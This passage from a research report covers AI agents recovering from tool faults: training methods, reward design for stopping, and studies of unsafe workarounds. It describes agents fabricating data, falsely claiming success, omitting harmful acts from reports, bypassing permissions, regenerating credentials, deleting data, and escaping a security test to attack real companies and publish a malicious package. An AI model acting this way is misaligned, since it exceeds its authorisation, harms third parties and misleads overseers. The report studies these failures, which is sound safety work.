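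Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. In 727 runs with errors reported in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The comparison is slightly biased against partial recovery, because a run needs at least two errors to count as partly recovered.

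### Noticing and diagnosing

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how well agents notice faults. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families made 1,920 runs at 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Most runs contained one planted fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced an error message. The fourth kind of fault was silent, meaning the tool call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list missing an item.

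Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when there was an error message and 58.8% when the fault was silent. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulty runs, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults. An AI judge decided whether an agent had noticed a fault based on what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed but said nothing was counted as having missed it.

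Noticing a fault did not clearly lead to recovery. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among faults of the same kind, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, but the link weakened when Kraishan adjusted for differences between models. The measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong fuel level and reports it as fact still counts as recovered if it changes nothing in the environment.

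Models that reason before answering noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their sibling models, but they changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Telling two Claude models to check every result made no measurable difference.

An agent that notices an error message still has to decide what to do about it. It should usually repeat the call after a dropped connection, change the call after an invalid value, and stop and tell the user after being denied permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested these responses in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

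Where the error appeared made a surprisingly large difference. When the harness returned the error as the result of the tool call, as it normally does, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the record and described it in the user's message instead, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

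But this change kept Llama models from giving up when they should. After errors that no retry could fix, Llama 3.3 70B stopped 95% of the time with the ordinary record and 2% of the time with the edited one. Keeping the failed call and adding the description in a new message raised the rate to 100%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B never stopped correctly in 60 attempts with the edited record, even when "Do not call any tool again" was added to it.

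Woo and colleagues then built software that guesses the kind of fault and adds a note with instructions for the model. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures from *When Tools Fail* (2026). Success on faults with error messages rose by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. The software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of these faults. A version that was always given the correct kind of fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points, so better diagnosis would probably help these agents a lot. On Kraishan's tasks, neither version made a measurable difference.

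### Undoing and checking

A retry is safe only if the first attempt had no effect or the service can recognise a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests software that checks the state of the environment before letting an agent retry. The check greatly reduced duplicate actions. In a task that involved recording an invoice, agents without the check already had a high success rate even though they sometimes recorded the invoice twice, so the success rate missed most of the benefit. The check can't help when it reads out-of-date information.

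Trying to recover can cause further problems. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that repeat a failing call, drift from the original goal, or make up the result they couldn't get. A made-up result is worse than an open failure because nobody who relies on it knows there is anything to fix. Adding a second model that compared the agent's claims with the tools' outputs increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication.

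### Practising on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound described a learner that had never practised in the situations its mistakes lead to. In 2011, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which gives the learner that practice:

1. The learner trains on the teacher's runs.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the software records every state it reaches. In the early rounds, the teacher may choose some of the actions.
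3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and returns to step 2.

If the learner's kart ends up on the grass, the teacher's label shows how to steer from there. In the kart-racing game, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A learner trained only on the teacher's laps did not improve when it was given more laps.

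Leaving aside a small term that depends on the number of rounds, the new bound is

expected cost ≤ teacher's cost + *uT*ε.

Here *T* is the number of steps, and ε is the learner's error rate in states it reaches on its own. The term *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With *T* = 100, ε = 0.001 and *u* = 2, mistakes add at most 0.2 to the cost. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is about 100 and the bound rises to 10, the same as the quadratic bound. So DAgger makes the bound linear only when a good teacher could correct the mistakes.

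Applying DAgger directly to language models would require an expert to label every step of thousands of long runs. The expert is usually a stronger model, so this is possible but expensive. Some newer methods have the stronger model write a whole repair instead.

### Planted faults with written repairs

For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) added errors such as timeouts, garbled data and expired passwords to tasks from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. Their software cut the record of each run at the first failure, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. Depending on the error, it had the agent retry, correct the call, switch to another tool, or explain why it couldn't finish.

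This produced about 50,000 training examples, four-fifths of which contained a failure. The researchers trained four models to reproduce the text, with extra weight on the corrective steps:

*L* = *L*<sub>all</sub> + λ*L*<sub>recovery</sub>

*L*<sub>all</sub> measures how badly the model predicts the whole example, *L*<sub>recovery</sub> does the same for the corrective steps only, and λ sets the weight of the second term. When the trained agent meets an error in use, the software also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and supplies its remedy. The table shows the share of failures from which agents recovered.

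| Base model | Untrained | Trained, no look-up | Trained, with look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 49% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 81% | 96% |

Training alone accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of each gain. The absolute numbers are somewhat suspect because GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results. The grader's guidelines also listed the expected recovery strategies, so a model trained to imitate GPT-5's repairs had an advantage.

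Vuddanti and colleagues say the gains carry over to errors outside the stored list, but their evidence is weak. Of the 12 scores they give for unseen errors, 11 match their main results to the first decimal place, and the other is 87.4%, compared with 78.4% in the main table. Two separate tests are unlikely to agree so closely, so these look like the same results reported twice.

### Starting from the model's own failures

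Planted errors may also differ from the ones an agent makes by itself. For *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore collected real failures. Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted terminal tasks several times each. They saved the computer's final state and a full record of what the model had done in every attempt, then kept the attempts that failed.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from each saved failure. The researchers told it that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed. Its instructions were to inspect what the failed attempt left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. The researchers kept about 10,000 continuations that passed the task's tests, after removing any that were malformed, repeated themselves or broke an explicit rule of the task.

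About 6,000 of these examples went into the first stage of training. The model was given the task and its own failed attempt, but was trained to predict only the stronger model's continuation. Including the failed attempt in the target would also have trained the model to repeat its mistakes.

ReTerm is close to DAgger, but in DAgger the learner stays in control, so the teacher also labels the states the learner reaches after a bad repair. In ReTerm the more competent teacher takes control once and does everything after that point, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own failed repairs.

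The second stage, reinforcement learning, provides that practice. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and the software saves the end state of one that failed. Later, the model makes 16 fresh attempts to continue from that state. Each attempt earns a reward if the task's tests pass, and training makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely. An attempt's score is

(its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

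If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If none succeeds, the model learns nothing from them. Each training update used eight ordinary tasks and two that started from a failure.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the model's success rate rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It reached 25.8% with the first stage alone, and 28.0% when ordinary reinforcement learning replaced the recovery version. The 6.8-point gap between the two versions is the best evidence for starting from failures, but it comes to about six tasks and could easily be luck. The evidence for the overall improvement is much stronger, because the model also rose from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

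The gains carried over to three other harnesses, where they ranged from 6.7 to 12.4 points. The model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't involve a terminal, so some of what it learnt was probably general problem-solving. Xie and colleagues also measured recovery separately. Their model recovered more often than the ordinary one from all five kinds of error they defined, but for every kind except misused commands, it recovered from at most 32% of errors.

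### Reinforcement learning and broken tools

Ordinary reinforcement learning already teaches some recovery, because a model that practises whole tasks makes mistakes and has to deal with them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared Qwen3-4B before and after such training. They inserted a wrong action and had both versions continue from the same state. Training raised the success rate from 38.6% to 51.3% in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake and from 22.9% to 38.5% in programming.

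Across all states, though, the trained model was slightly worse than the untrained one at choosing the next action. It did better in 46.8% of programming states and 42.8% of game states. After an inserted error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. So the training taught the model to repair mistakes but not to make fewer of them. This is reasonable for an agent that can rerun its code, but bad for one that is making payments.

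Agents seem to need more specific practice to handle broken tools. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model on 937 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The simulator could make a tool fail briefly, so that retrying worked; block it permanently but leave another route open; or block every route, so that the agent should stop and refer the customer to a person. Even when its route was open, each call had a 40% chance of going wrong, a much higher rate than in normal use.

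The researchers also wrote notes for the model about how often each tool recovers and which tools could replace it. The table shows success under faults on 402 new shop tasks.

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After training | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training did. The untrained model succeeded 64.3% of the time without faults, so even the best combination recovered less than half of the drop in success rate that the faults caused.

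Little of the training gain carried over to other work. Without notes, the gain was 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 points on a separate test of tool use, and too small to distinguish from noise on telecoms tasks. The model had seen all the fault types in training, so these results cover new tasks and tools but not new faults. Standard reinforcement learning left success under faults almost unchanged, which suggests that practice with a model's own mistakes does not prepare it for tools that fail.

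The simulator also made retrying safer than in real life. Whenever a call returned an error, the action had not happened. Training there does not reward a model for checking whether an invoice went out before sending it again.

Researchers are applying the same idea to robots. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) describes training robot-control models by starting them from saved states just after a wrong action and using software to check whether they correct the mistake.

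### When stopping was the right answer

Training agents to recover from setbacks could make them more dangerous. If the reward is 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, any workaround that might succeed has a higher expected reward than stopping. An agent that learns to get past every obstacle may treat a refusal of permission as another obstacle.

The training data in PALADIN show how this could happen. In one table in the paper, agents that lack permission are supposed to stop and report it. But in a sample stored remedy for refused access and failed logins, the agent regenerates its credentials, switches to a different proxy server and connects successfully. An administrator might do this, but an agent that nobody has authorised to change credentials should not, and it can't tell from an error code whether it is authorised.

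ReTerm filtered for broken rules only in the stronger model's examples. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final state, so a repair that broke a rule along the way received the same reward as one that didn't.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the pressure on agents to carry on comes from much more than recovery training. Human raters prefer confident answers that complete the task, benchmarks give no credit for a justified pause, and companies track completion rates. They cite a finding that some graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

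The best experimental support for the worry comes from a study of ordinary training. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but that gave more reward for breaking them. In one, the agent could get more real work done by exceeding its limit on calls to an outside service. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with reward only for the amount of work done, did more work but also broke the limit more often. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, but after training the model profited from violations in 97.9% of its attempts at a task with such a limit.

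Chen and colleagues decided against rewarding good stopping because they feared that their agent would learn to give up too early. A simple calculation supports this concern. In the last phase of their training, a quarter of the tasks were impossible. If a correct stop earned 1, the same as completing a task, an agent that always stopped at once would average 0.25. An agent that never stopped and completed 20% of the possible tasks, about the untrained model's rate, would average 0.15, ignoring partial credit.

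The problem comes from the size of the reward. If a correct stop earned 0.3, always stopping would average only 0.075. In the simulator, trainers know which tasks are impossible, so they can withhold the reward when an agent gives up on a possible one. Outside a simulator, it is harder to tell which tasks are impossible.

Evaluators can also give credit for stopping. ToolMaze, the benchmark Woo and colleagues used, counts a stop as a pass when the fault is permanent. One set of its instructions tells agents to report which step failed and why.

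Training can also teach agents to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded agents for asking about information that was really missing and penalised them for asking nothing. The agents then asked better questions on new tasks and completed more of them. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that was first taught when to ask the user for missing information and when to hand back control, for example before a payment or a deletion. It was trained to get past obstacles by itself only after that.

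Shen tried a penalty instead. It subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of any run that had broken a rule at any point, even if the agent later put things right. To change which behaviour pays best, the penalty must satisfy

penalty > best reward with a violation − best reward without one.

If the best honest run scores 0.6 and the best dishonest one scores 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 for cheating is too small, because the dishonest run still scores 0.7. A model trained with a penalty of 1 completed 89.1% of new tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on task reward alone. Both models did all the required work. The training tasks involved resource limits and the new ones involved approvals and changing evidence, so the effect of the training extended to different kinds of rules.

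This is encouraging, but the penalty depends on software recognising violations. The agent in Rahman's collection that freed disk space by deleting weeks of results may not have broken any written rule.

Nobody appears to have published the most relevant experiment, which would train agents to recover and then measure both their success and their harmful or unauthorised workarounds. PALADIN comes closest, because it measures how often an agent falsely claims success after a failure. That rate fell from 71% to 17% for the Gemma model and from 82% to 19% for the Llama model, as judged by GPT-5. So recovery training can reduce one kind of unsafe recovery, at least when the training examples include failures that are reported honestly. The measure does not cover agents that succeed by unauthorised means.

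Even agents with no recovery training resort to bad workarounds. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without help, it wrote a file of made-up results in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. When given a note that retrying wouldn't work and that it should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and made nothing up. The test used only six tasks, and with the note, the agent didn't have to diagnose the error itself.

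A harness can also block risky actions whatever the model has learnt. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 scenarios with seven model families. Their software paused the agent when it lacked necessary information, couldn't confirm an earlier result, or had no approval for a serious step. It stopped 87.5–91% of hazardous actions but left only 75–92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

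## Whether a mishap causes unsafe behaviour or exposes it

In the test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent sometimes wrote a file of made-up results when its data service refused access. One could blame the service, because the agent would have had real data if the service had worked, or the model, because being refused access doesn't justify inventing data.

### Misfortune or disposition

On the misfortune reading, the people who set up the run are at fault. They let the agent reach a state they should have prevented, often with more access than the task needed, and told it to finish the job. The agent followed its instructions with the tools it had. The same model usually does the same task without trouble when nothing is broken, which suggests that the environment needs fixing. The environment is also often easier to fix. An engineer can remove an unneeded administrator login in a minute,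 while retraining a model takes far longer and may cause new problems.

On the disposition reading, the mishap only revealed how the model acts when something blocks it. An error message about a missing web page contains no instruction to go through the owner's other files. The agent could have stopped and told the user, but it did something harmful instead. Repairing that page would prevent one incident, but agents in ordinary use will keep running into dead links, missing files and full disks, and the model will keep responding the same way.

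The disagreement is about what a sound model would have done in the same state, knowing only what this agent knew. If a sound model would have done the same harm, the agent was unlucky. If it would have stopped, the environment created an opportunity for harm but doesn't explain why the agent took it.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about people, which they call moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that it arises when people judge someone partly for things outside that person's control. Thomas Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976) is one of the papers that started the debate, and two of the kinds of luck it describes matter here. Robert Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* gives an example of each. The first is luck in results, as when two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian. The second is luck in circumstances, as when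 two judges would both take a bribe, but only one is offered one.

In Rahman and colleagues' collection, the agent that cleared a directory to free disk space had bad luck of both kinds. The disk filled up during its run, and the directory held the only copy of weeks of work. A backup would have prevented the loss, but the agent's choice would have been just as careless.

The misfortune reading is most persuasive when luck affects the results of a choice. An agent can act sensibly on what it knows and still do damage, so the size of the damage is weak evidence of how good the choice was. Bad luck in the circumstances an agent faces is a weaker excuse. The judge who took the bribe was unlucky to be offered it, but the other judge, who would also have taken one, is no more trustworthy. Likewise, on the disposition reading, a model gets no credit for runs in which nothing happened to go wrong.

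Circumstances are even less of an excuse for a model's unsafe behaviour than for a person's. A judge may go a whole career without being offered a bribe, but a company may run the same model millions of times, and the model will encounter nearly every common fault across those runs.

### Seven ordinary faults

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cornell University, reports the most direct experiment on this question. The researchers gave agents harmless requests, such as summarising a file in two sentences, on a computer with one fault. Nobody tried to trick the agents. The table shows how often each fault led to behaviour the researchers rated medium or high in severity.

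| Fault | Request | Runs | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server reports too many requests | Analyse an online data file | 180 | 92% |
| File open only to administrators | Report one value in it | 180 | 89% |
| File missing from the computer | Summarise it | 180 | 81% |
| Permission denied for a file | Summarise it | 180 | 80% |
| Web address returns "not found" | Analyse the data there | 840 | 70% |
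| Web page lacks the details requested | Report the details | 180 | 14% |
| Script needs software that isn't installed | Run the script | 180 | 11% |

These 1,920 runs used six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, plus Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5 ran under four harnesses (Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code), and each of the other models ran under one or two of them. Another 80 runs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

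The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to check each run for 13 kinds of behaviour, which they had defined after studying GPT-5's runs. These include searching far beyond the task, misreporting what happened, contacting outsiders, weakening security settings and disclosing private information. Low severity meant narrow behaviour with negligible risk. Medium meant a broader or more than negligible risk, even if something blocked the attempt. High meant a substantial risk to privacy, security or safety, or serious consequences outside the computer.

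Of the 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs contained two on average. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks with no fault, the researchers found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

Agents took 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with a fault and 0.41 in runs without one. Faults also make runs two to three times longer, which gives an agent more chances to misbehave, but the extra length explains little of the difference in harmful behaviour because the rate per step is so much higher.

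The agents' final reports to the user left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. Some of these were only plans or failed attempts, but the reports also left out 41% of the ones that the agents successfully carried out, so a user who read only the final report would often not know about them.

Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and saw unsafe behaviour at all of them. At higher effort, the model generally made more attempts to get round a website's restrictions, gain administrator rights and switch off connection security.

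In one run during the study's preparation, the researchers asked an agent to open a text file on a colleague's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent wrote a program to guess similar web addresses, searched web archives, found the colleague's public code collections and read every text file in them. One file was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

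Much of that was luck in the outcome. If the files had held only shopping lists, nobody outside the team would have heard about the run. But the agent had been asked to read one missing file, and it would still have collected everything it could find by the person who wrote it.

### Objections to the headline figure

Several of the faults made the task impossible by any proper means. The missing files did not exist anywhere, and the incomplete web page never contained the details. So the study measures what agents do when they are stuck, not how often they get stuck. Someone who favours the misfortune reading could add that it's unfair to give an agent an impossible job and then blame it for trying.

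The agents could always have stopped and reported the problem, and they usually did when software was missing or a web page was incomplete. The wording of the requests may partly explain why. One request to run the script asked the agent to report "output or errors", and another asked whether a certain step had completed. An agent that hit the error could satisfy either request by describing it. If that is why unsafe behaviour was rare, agents may cope well with failure when honestly reporting it counts as finishing the job. The study didn't test this, and the faults also differed in other ways.

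The severity ratings are more open to dispute. Under the researchers' guidelines, an agent that gives the user a specific command for loosening a file's permissions commits a medium-severity offence. This kind of advice was the most common offence in GPT-5's permission-denied runs, with 42 cases in 72 runs. Many users would be happy with an agent that stopped and told them how to fix the problem. Drafting an email to a file's owner was also a medium-severity offence, even if the agent never sent it. When agents did send emails, they used a simulated tool, so nobody received them.

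In both permission faults, the machine granted administrator rights without requiring a password. An agent that used them to read the file, then gave the user the value they had asked for, could receive a high rating for doing so. Whether that was wrong depends on whether the user was entitled to see the file, which wasn't stated in the requests. Other cases are clearer. One agent that couldn't open a protected file printed all the computer's environment settings, which exposed the researchers' OpenAI access key as well as the value it was looking for.

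Some of the behaviours look like mistakes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, distinguishes capability failures from unsafe behaviour directed at a harmful goal. In one of the Cornell runs, the agent received a search page instead of a data file, treated the page's code as data and reported meaningless findings to the user. The report was false, but the agent may not have understood what it had downloaded.

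The automated ratings were fairly reliable by the study's own checks. After the researchers rewrote their severity guidelines, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 150 runs rated unsafe and agreed on 82% of them. If that held for every such run, the 64.9% would fall to about 53%, though Gemini might also have flagged runs that the first model passed.

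GPT-5, an older model, accounts for 912 of the 2,000 runs. Opus 4.8, the newest model, was tested on only four of the seven faults and behaved unsafely in 53 of its 80 runs (66%). The other models averaged 83% on the same four faults, counted equally. Their rate across all seven is a less fair comparison because it includes the two mildest faults, which Opus didn't face. Opus also omitted a smaller share of its unsafe behaviours from its reports (32%) than the other models did. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that newer models do better.

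Accounting for these objections would lower the 64.9% figure, but it would not fully explain the difference between runs with and without a fault. Both kinds of run were judged by the same guidelines, and almost no unsafe behaviour was found when the environment worked.

### The part played by the harness

GPT-5 had different kinds of problems under different harnesses. The table gives counts for four kinds of behaviour in its 120 runs per harness with the "not found" fault.

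| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing the web for other copies | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Contacting outsiders, or preparing to | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakening connection security | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

The model and the fault were the same throughout, so the harness must account for much of the difference in behaviour. Each harness gives the model different tools and instructions. A company that tested GPT-5 only in Codex would worry about false claims, while one that tested it only in HAL would worry about emails to strangers. Neither could safely assume its result would hold in another harness.

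A setting in Claude Code had a smaller effect. Half of the Opus 4.8 runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a user-set goal. The researchers counted 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours with this mode and 39 without it. In one run with the mode on, the agent found that the network was blocking the site it needed, noted this and stopped. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got round the block and saved instructions for doing so in its permanent notes. This case favours the view that mishaps cause unsafe behaviour, because the agent had stopped properly before the software restarted it.

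Harness designers can't solve the problem just by limiting how long agents run. Stopping every run at ten steps would have prevented 20% of the runs with unsafe behaviour in the main experiment, but would also have cut short 11% of the successful runs without a fault.

### Harm that nobody planted

While the Cornell team broke its environments on purpose, Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in runs that other people had collected, mostly to measure success. Their main AI judge found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. It judged none of the actions necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

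Even if each of these actions came from a different run, they would appear in only 2.6% of runs, far below 64.9%. But the audit focused on more serious acts, and most of the runs had no planted fault. The researchers report that many of the actions came late in long runs, when the agent was deleting files or freeing resources so it could continue. They didn't count how many followed a mishap, so the audit can't show how much mishaps raise the risk.

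It does show that between 3 and 14 of the 1,147 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action despite their passing scores, depending on which AI judge did the counting. In one solved run, the agent had shut down the program that was recording its session. Of the 65 such actions, 54% were on steps labelled correct, since an agent can stay on course to solve its task while destroying someone else's files.

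Users report similar incidents in ordinary work. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 public problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of which they rated as high or critical severity. More than 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up a system. In one, a developer asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for passwords and keys, found some in a settings file and sent them to an outside service.

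Many of the reported incidents happened during bug fixing. This may be because bug fixing starts with something broken, but it is also among the most common uses of these tools, and the reports don't show how many bug fixes went well. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that agents change the environment or claim false success rather than stopping. Their data can't show how often agents do this, because users rarely file complaints about an agent that stopped and explained the problem.

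The incidents support one part of the disposition reading, that ordinary use creates many occasions for harm. They are less helpful for deciding what is to blame. The researchers examined 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, but these judgements are uncertain because public reports seldom include a full record of the run.

### What a matched comparison can show

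The Cornell experiment compared runs of the same tasks with and without a fault. The large difference shows that faults trigger unsafe behaviour, but it would appear whether faults cause that behaviour or expose it. To find out what the model contributes, researchers have to keep the fault the same and change the model.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models and 102 software repairs. They made each repair impossible without outside help, for example by giving the agent no permission to edit the code. Each model made 543 attempts of at most 80 steps each, and could end a run honestly by submitting its work as unverified. The researchers then repeated the attempts with an extra tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it.

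The table shows how often each model made an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. Several figures are calculated from the counts and changes in the paper.

| Model | Ordinary tools | With the hand-off tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.3% | 0% |
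| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0% | 0% |

The tasks, faults and harness were the same for every model, so the gap between 18% and zero must come from the models, as we would expect if they differ in disposition. An impossible task also doesn't force an agent to misbehave, since most models almost always found another way to end the run.

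These rates are much lower than the Cornell ones, mainly because Chen and colleagues counted only five specific kinds of request. Their agents were also repairing code in a closed environment and had no email tool. Neither study measured a general rate of unsafe recovery.

By about the eighth step, agents typically had enough evidence that they needed outside help, and every unsafe request came after that point. They then made another 39 tool calls on average. Chen and colleagues argue that this persistence drives the unsafe requests. Their results for individual models don't fit that well, because persisting too long and making unsafe requests seem to be separate tendencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up all its steps in more than three-quarters of its runs but rarely did anything unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its steps, yet it made unsafe requests about seven times as often.

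The hand-off tool cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate by three-quarters without any change to the model. A model's disposition to act recklessly therefore depends on the situation, including whether there is an obvious way to ask for help. The tool had a small drawback. In ten runs, an agent handed over a temporary problem that would have cleared if it had kept trying.

A difference between models can also reflect ability. In the Cornell study, five of the 13 kinds of behaviour, including probing websites and getting round their restrictions, became more common with each more capable OpenAI model. An older model may do less of this because it is more cautious, or because it can't write the necessary program. The rate alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that is safe only because it lacks the skill may not stay safe after an upgrade.

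For someone running agents, both the faults and the model matter, because the rate of harm after faults is

share of runs that meet a fault × chance of unsafe behaviour after a fault.

If a company used Gemini 3.5 Flash with ordinary tools and 5% of its coding runs met a barrier like the ones in this experiment, about 9 runs in 1,000 would include an unsafe request. Preventing half of the faults would reduce that to about 4.5, and adding the hand-off tool instead would reduce it to about 2. Switching to GPT-5.6 Terra would reduce it to about 0.2, even if the company repaired none of the faults.

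## The Claude security-test incidents and Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Researchers broke the environment on purpose in those experiments, but something similar happened by accident in Anthropic's own security tests, and the agents' actions reached real companies.

Before Anthropic releases its models, it measures how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a particular machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises involved in the incidents. Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

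Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The search covered 141,006 runs and turned up three incidents within a day. Anthropic found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, covers all four incidents, which involved seven runs by four models.

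### How each run went wrong

Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 found login details that gave it a route to the real internet. It also found a document about a user at the fictional company who regularly installed a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. By about action 67 of 1,881, the model had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for its target to install it.

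Getting an account on PyPI took most of the run. The model needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It published the package around action 1,400. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, all of them apparently run by security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents had independently identified the package.

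The second incident involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and the model found it gone at action 486 of 1,329. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet, ran tests to see whether it was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica of the whole internet. The model assumed that nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. At action 1,238 it recognised that the machine belonged to a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

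Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its proper target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records, altered some, deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The same thing happened in three other runs of this exercise, though less aggressively.

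An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made the target machine in its exercise unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. In the meantime, it got into an outsider's machine, collected more login details and read one person's personal information.

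Only the Mythos 5 run took its decisive turn near the start, within the first 4% of its actions. Opus 4.7 was 88% of the way through when it found the real company. The other three models were stuck before they attacked anyone real, much like the agents in the Cornell experiment, whose files did not exist. Mythos 5 was not obviously stuck, and Anthropic thinks its plan might have been the intended solution if PyPI had been part of the simulation.

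### The July verdict and its weak point

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, models are told to attack a target, and the exercises often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that the target is real. The models had also pursued only the flag. The research model, the newest of the three that Anthropic knew about, had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company, which suggested that newer models might handle such situations better.

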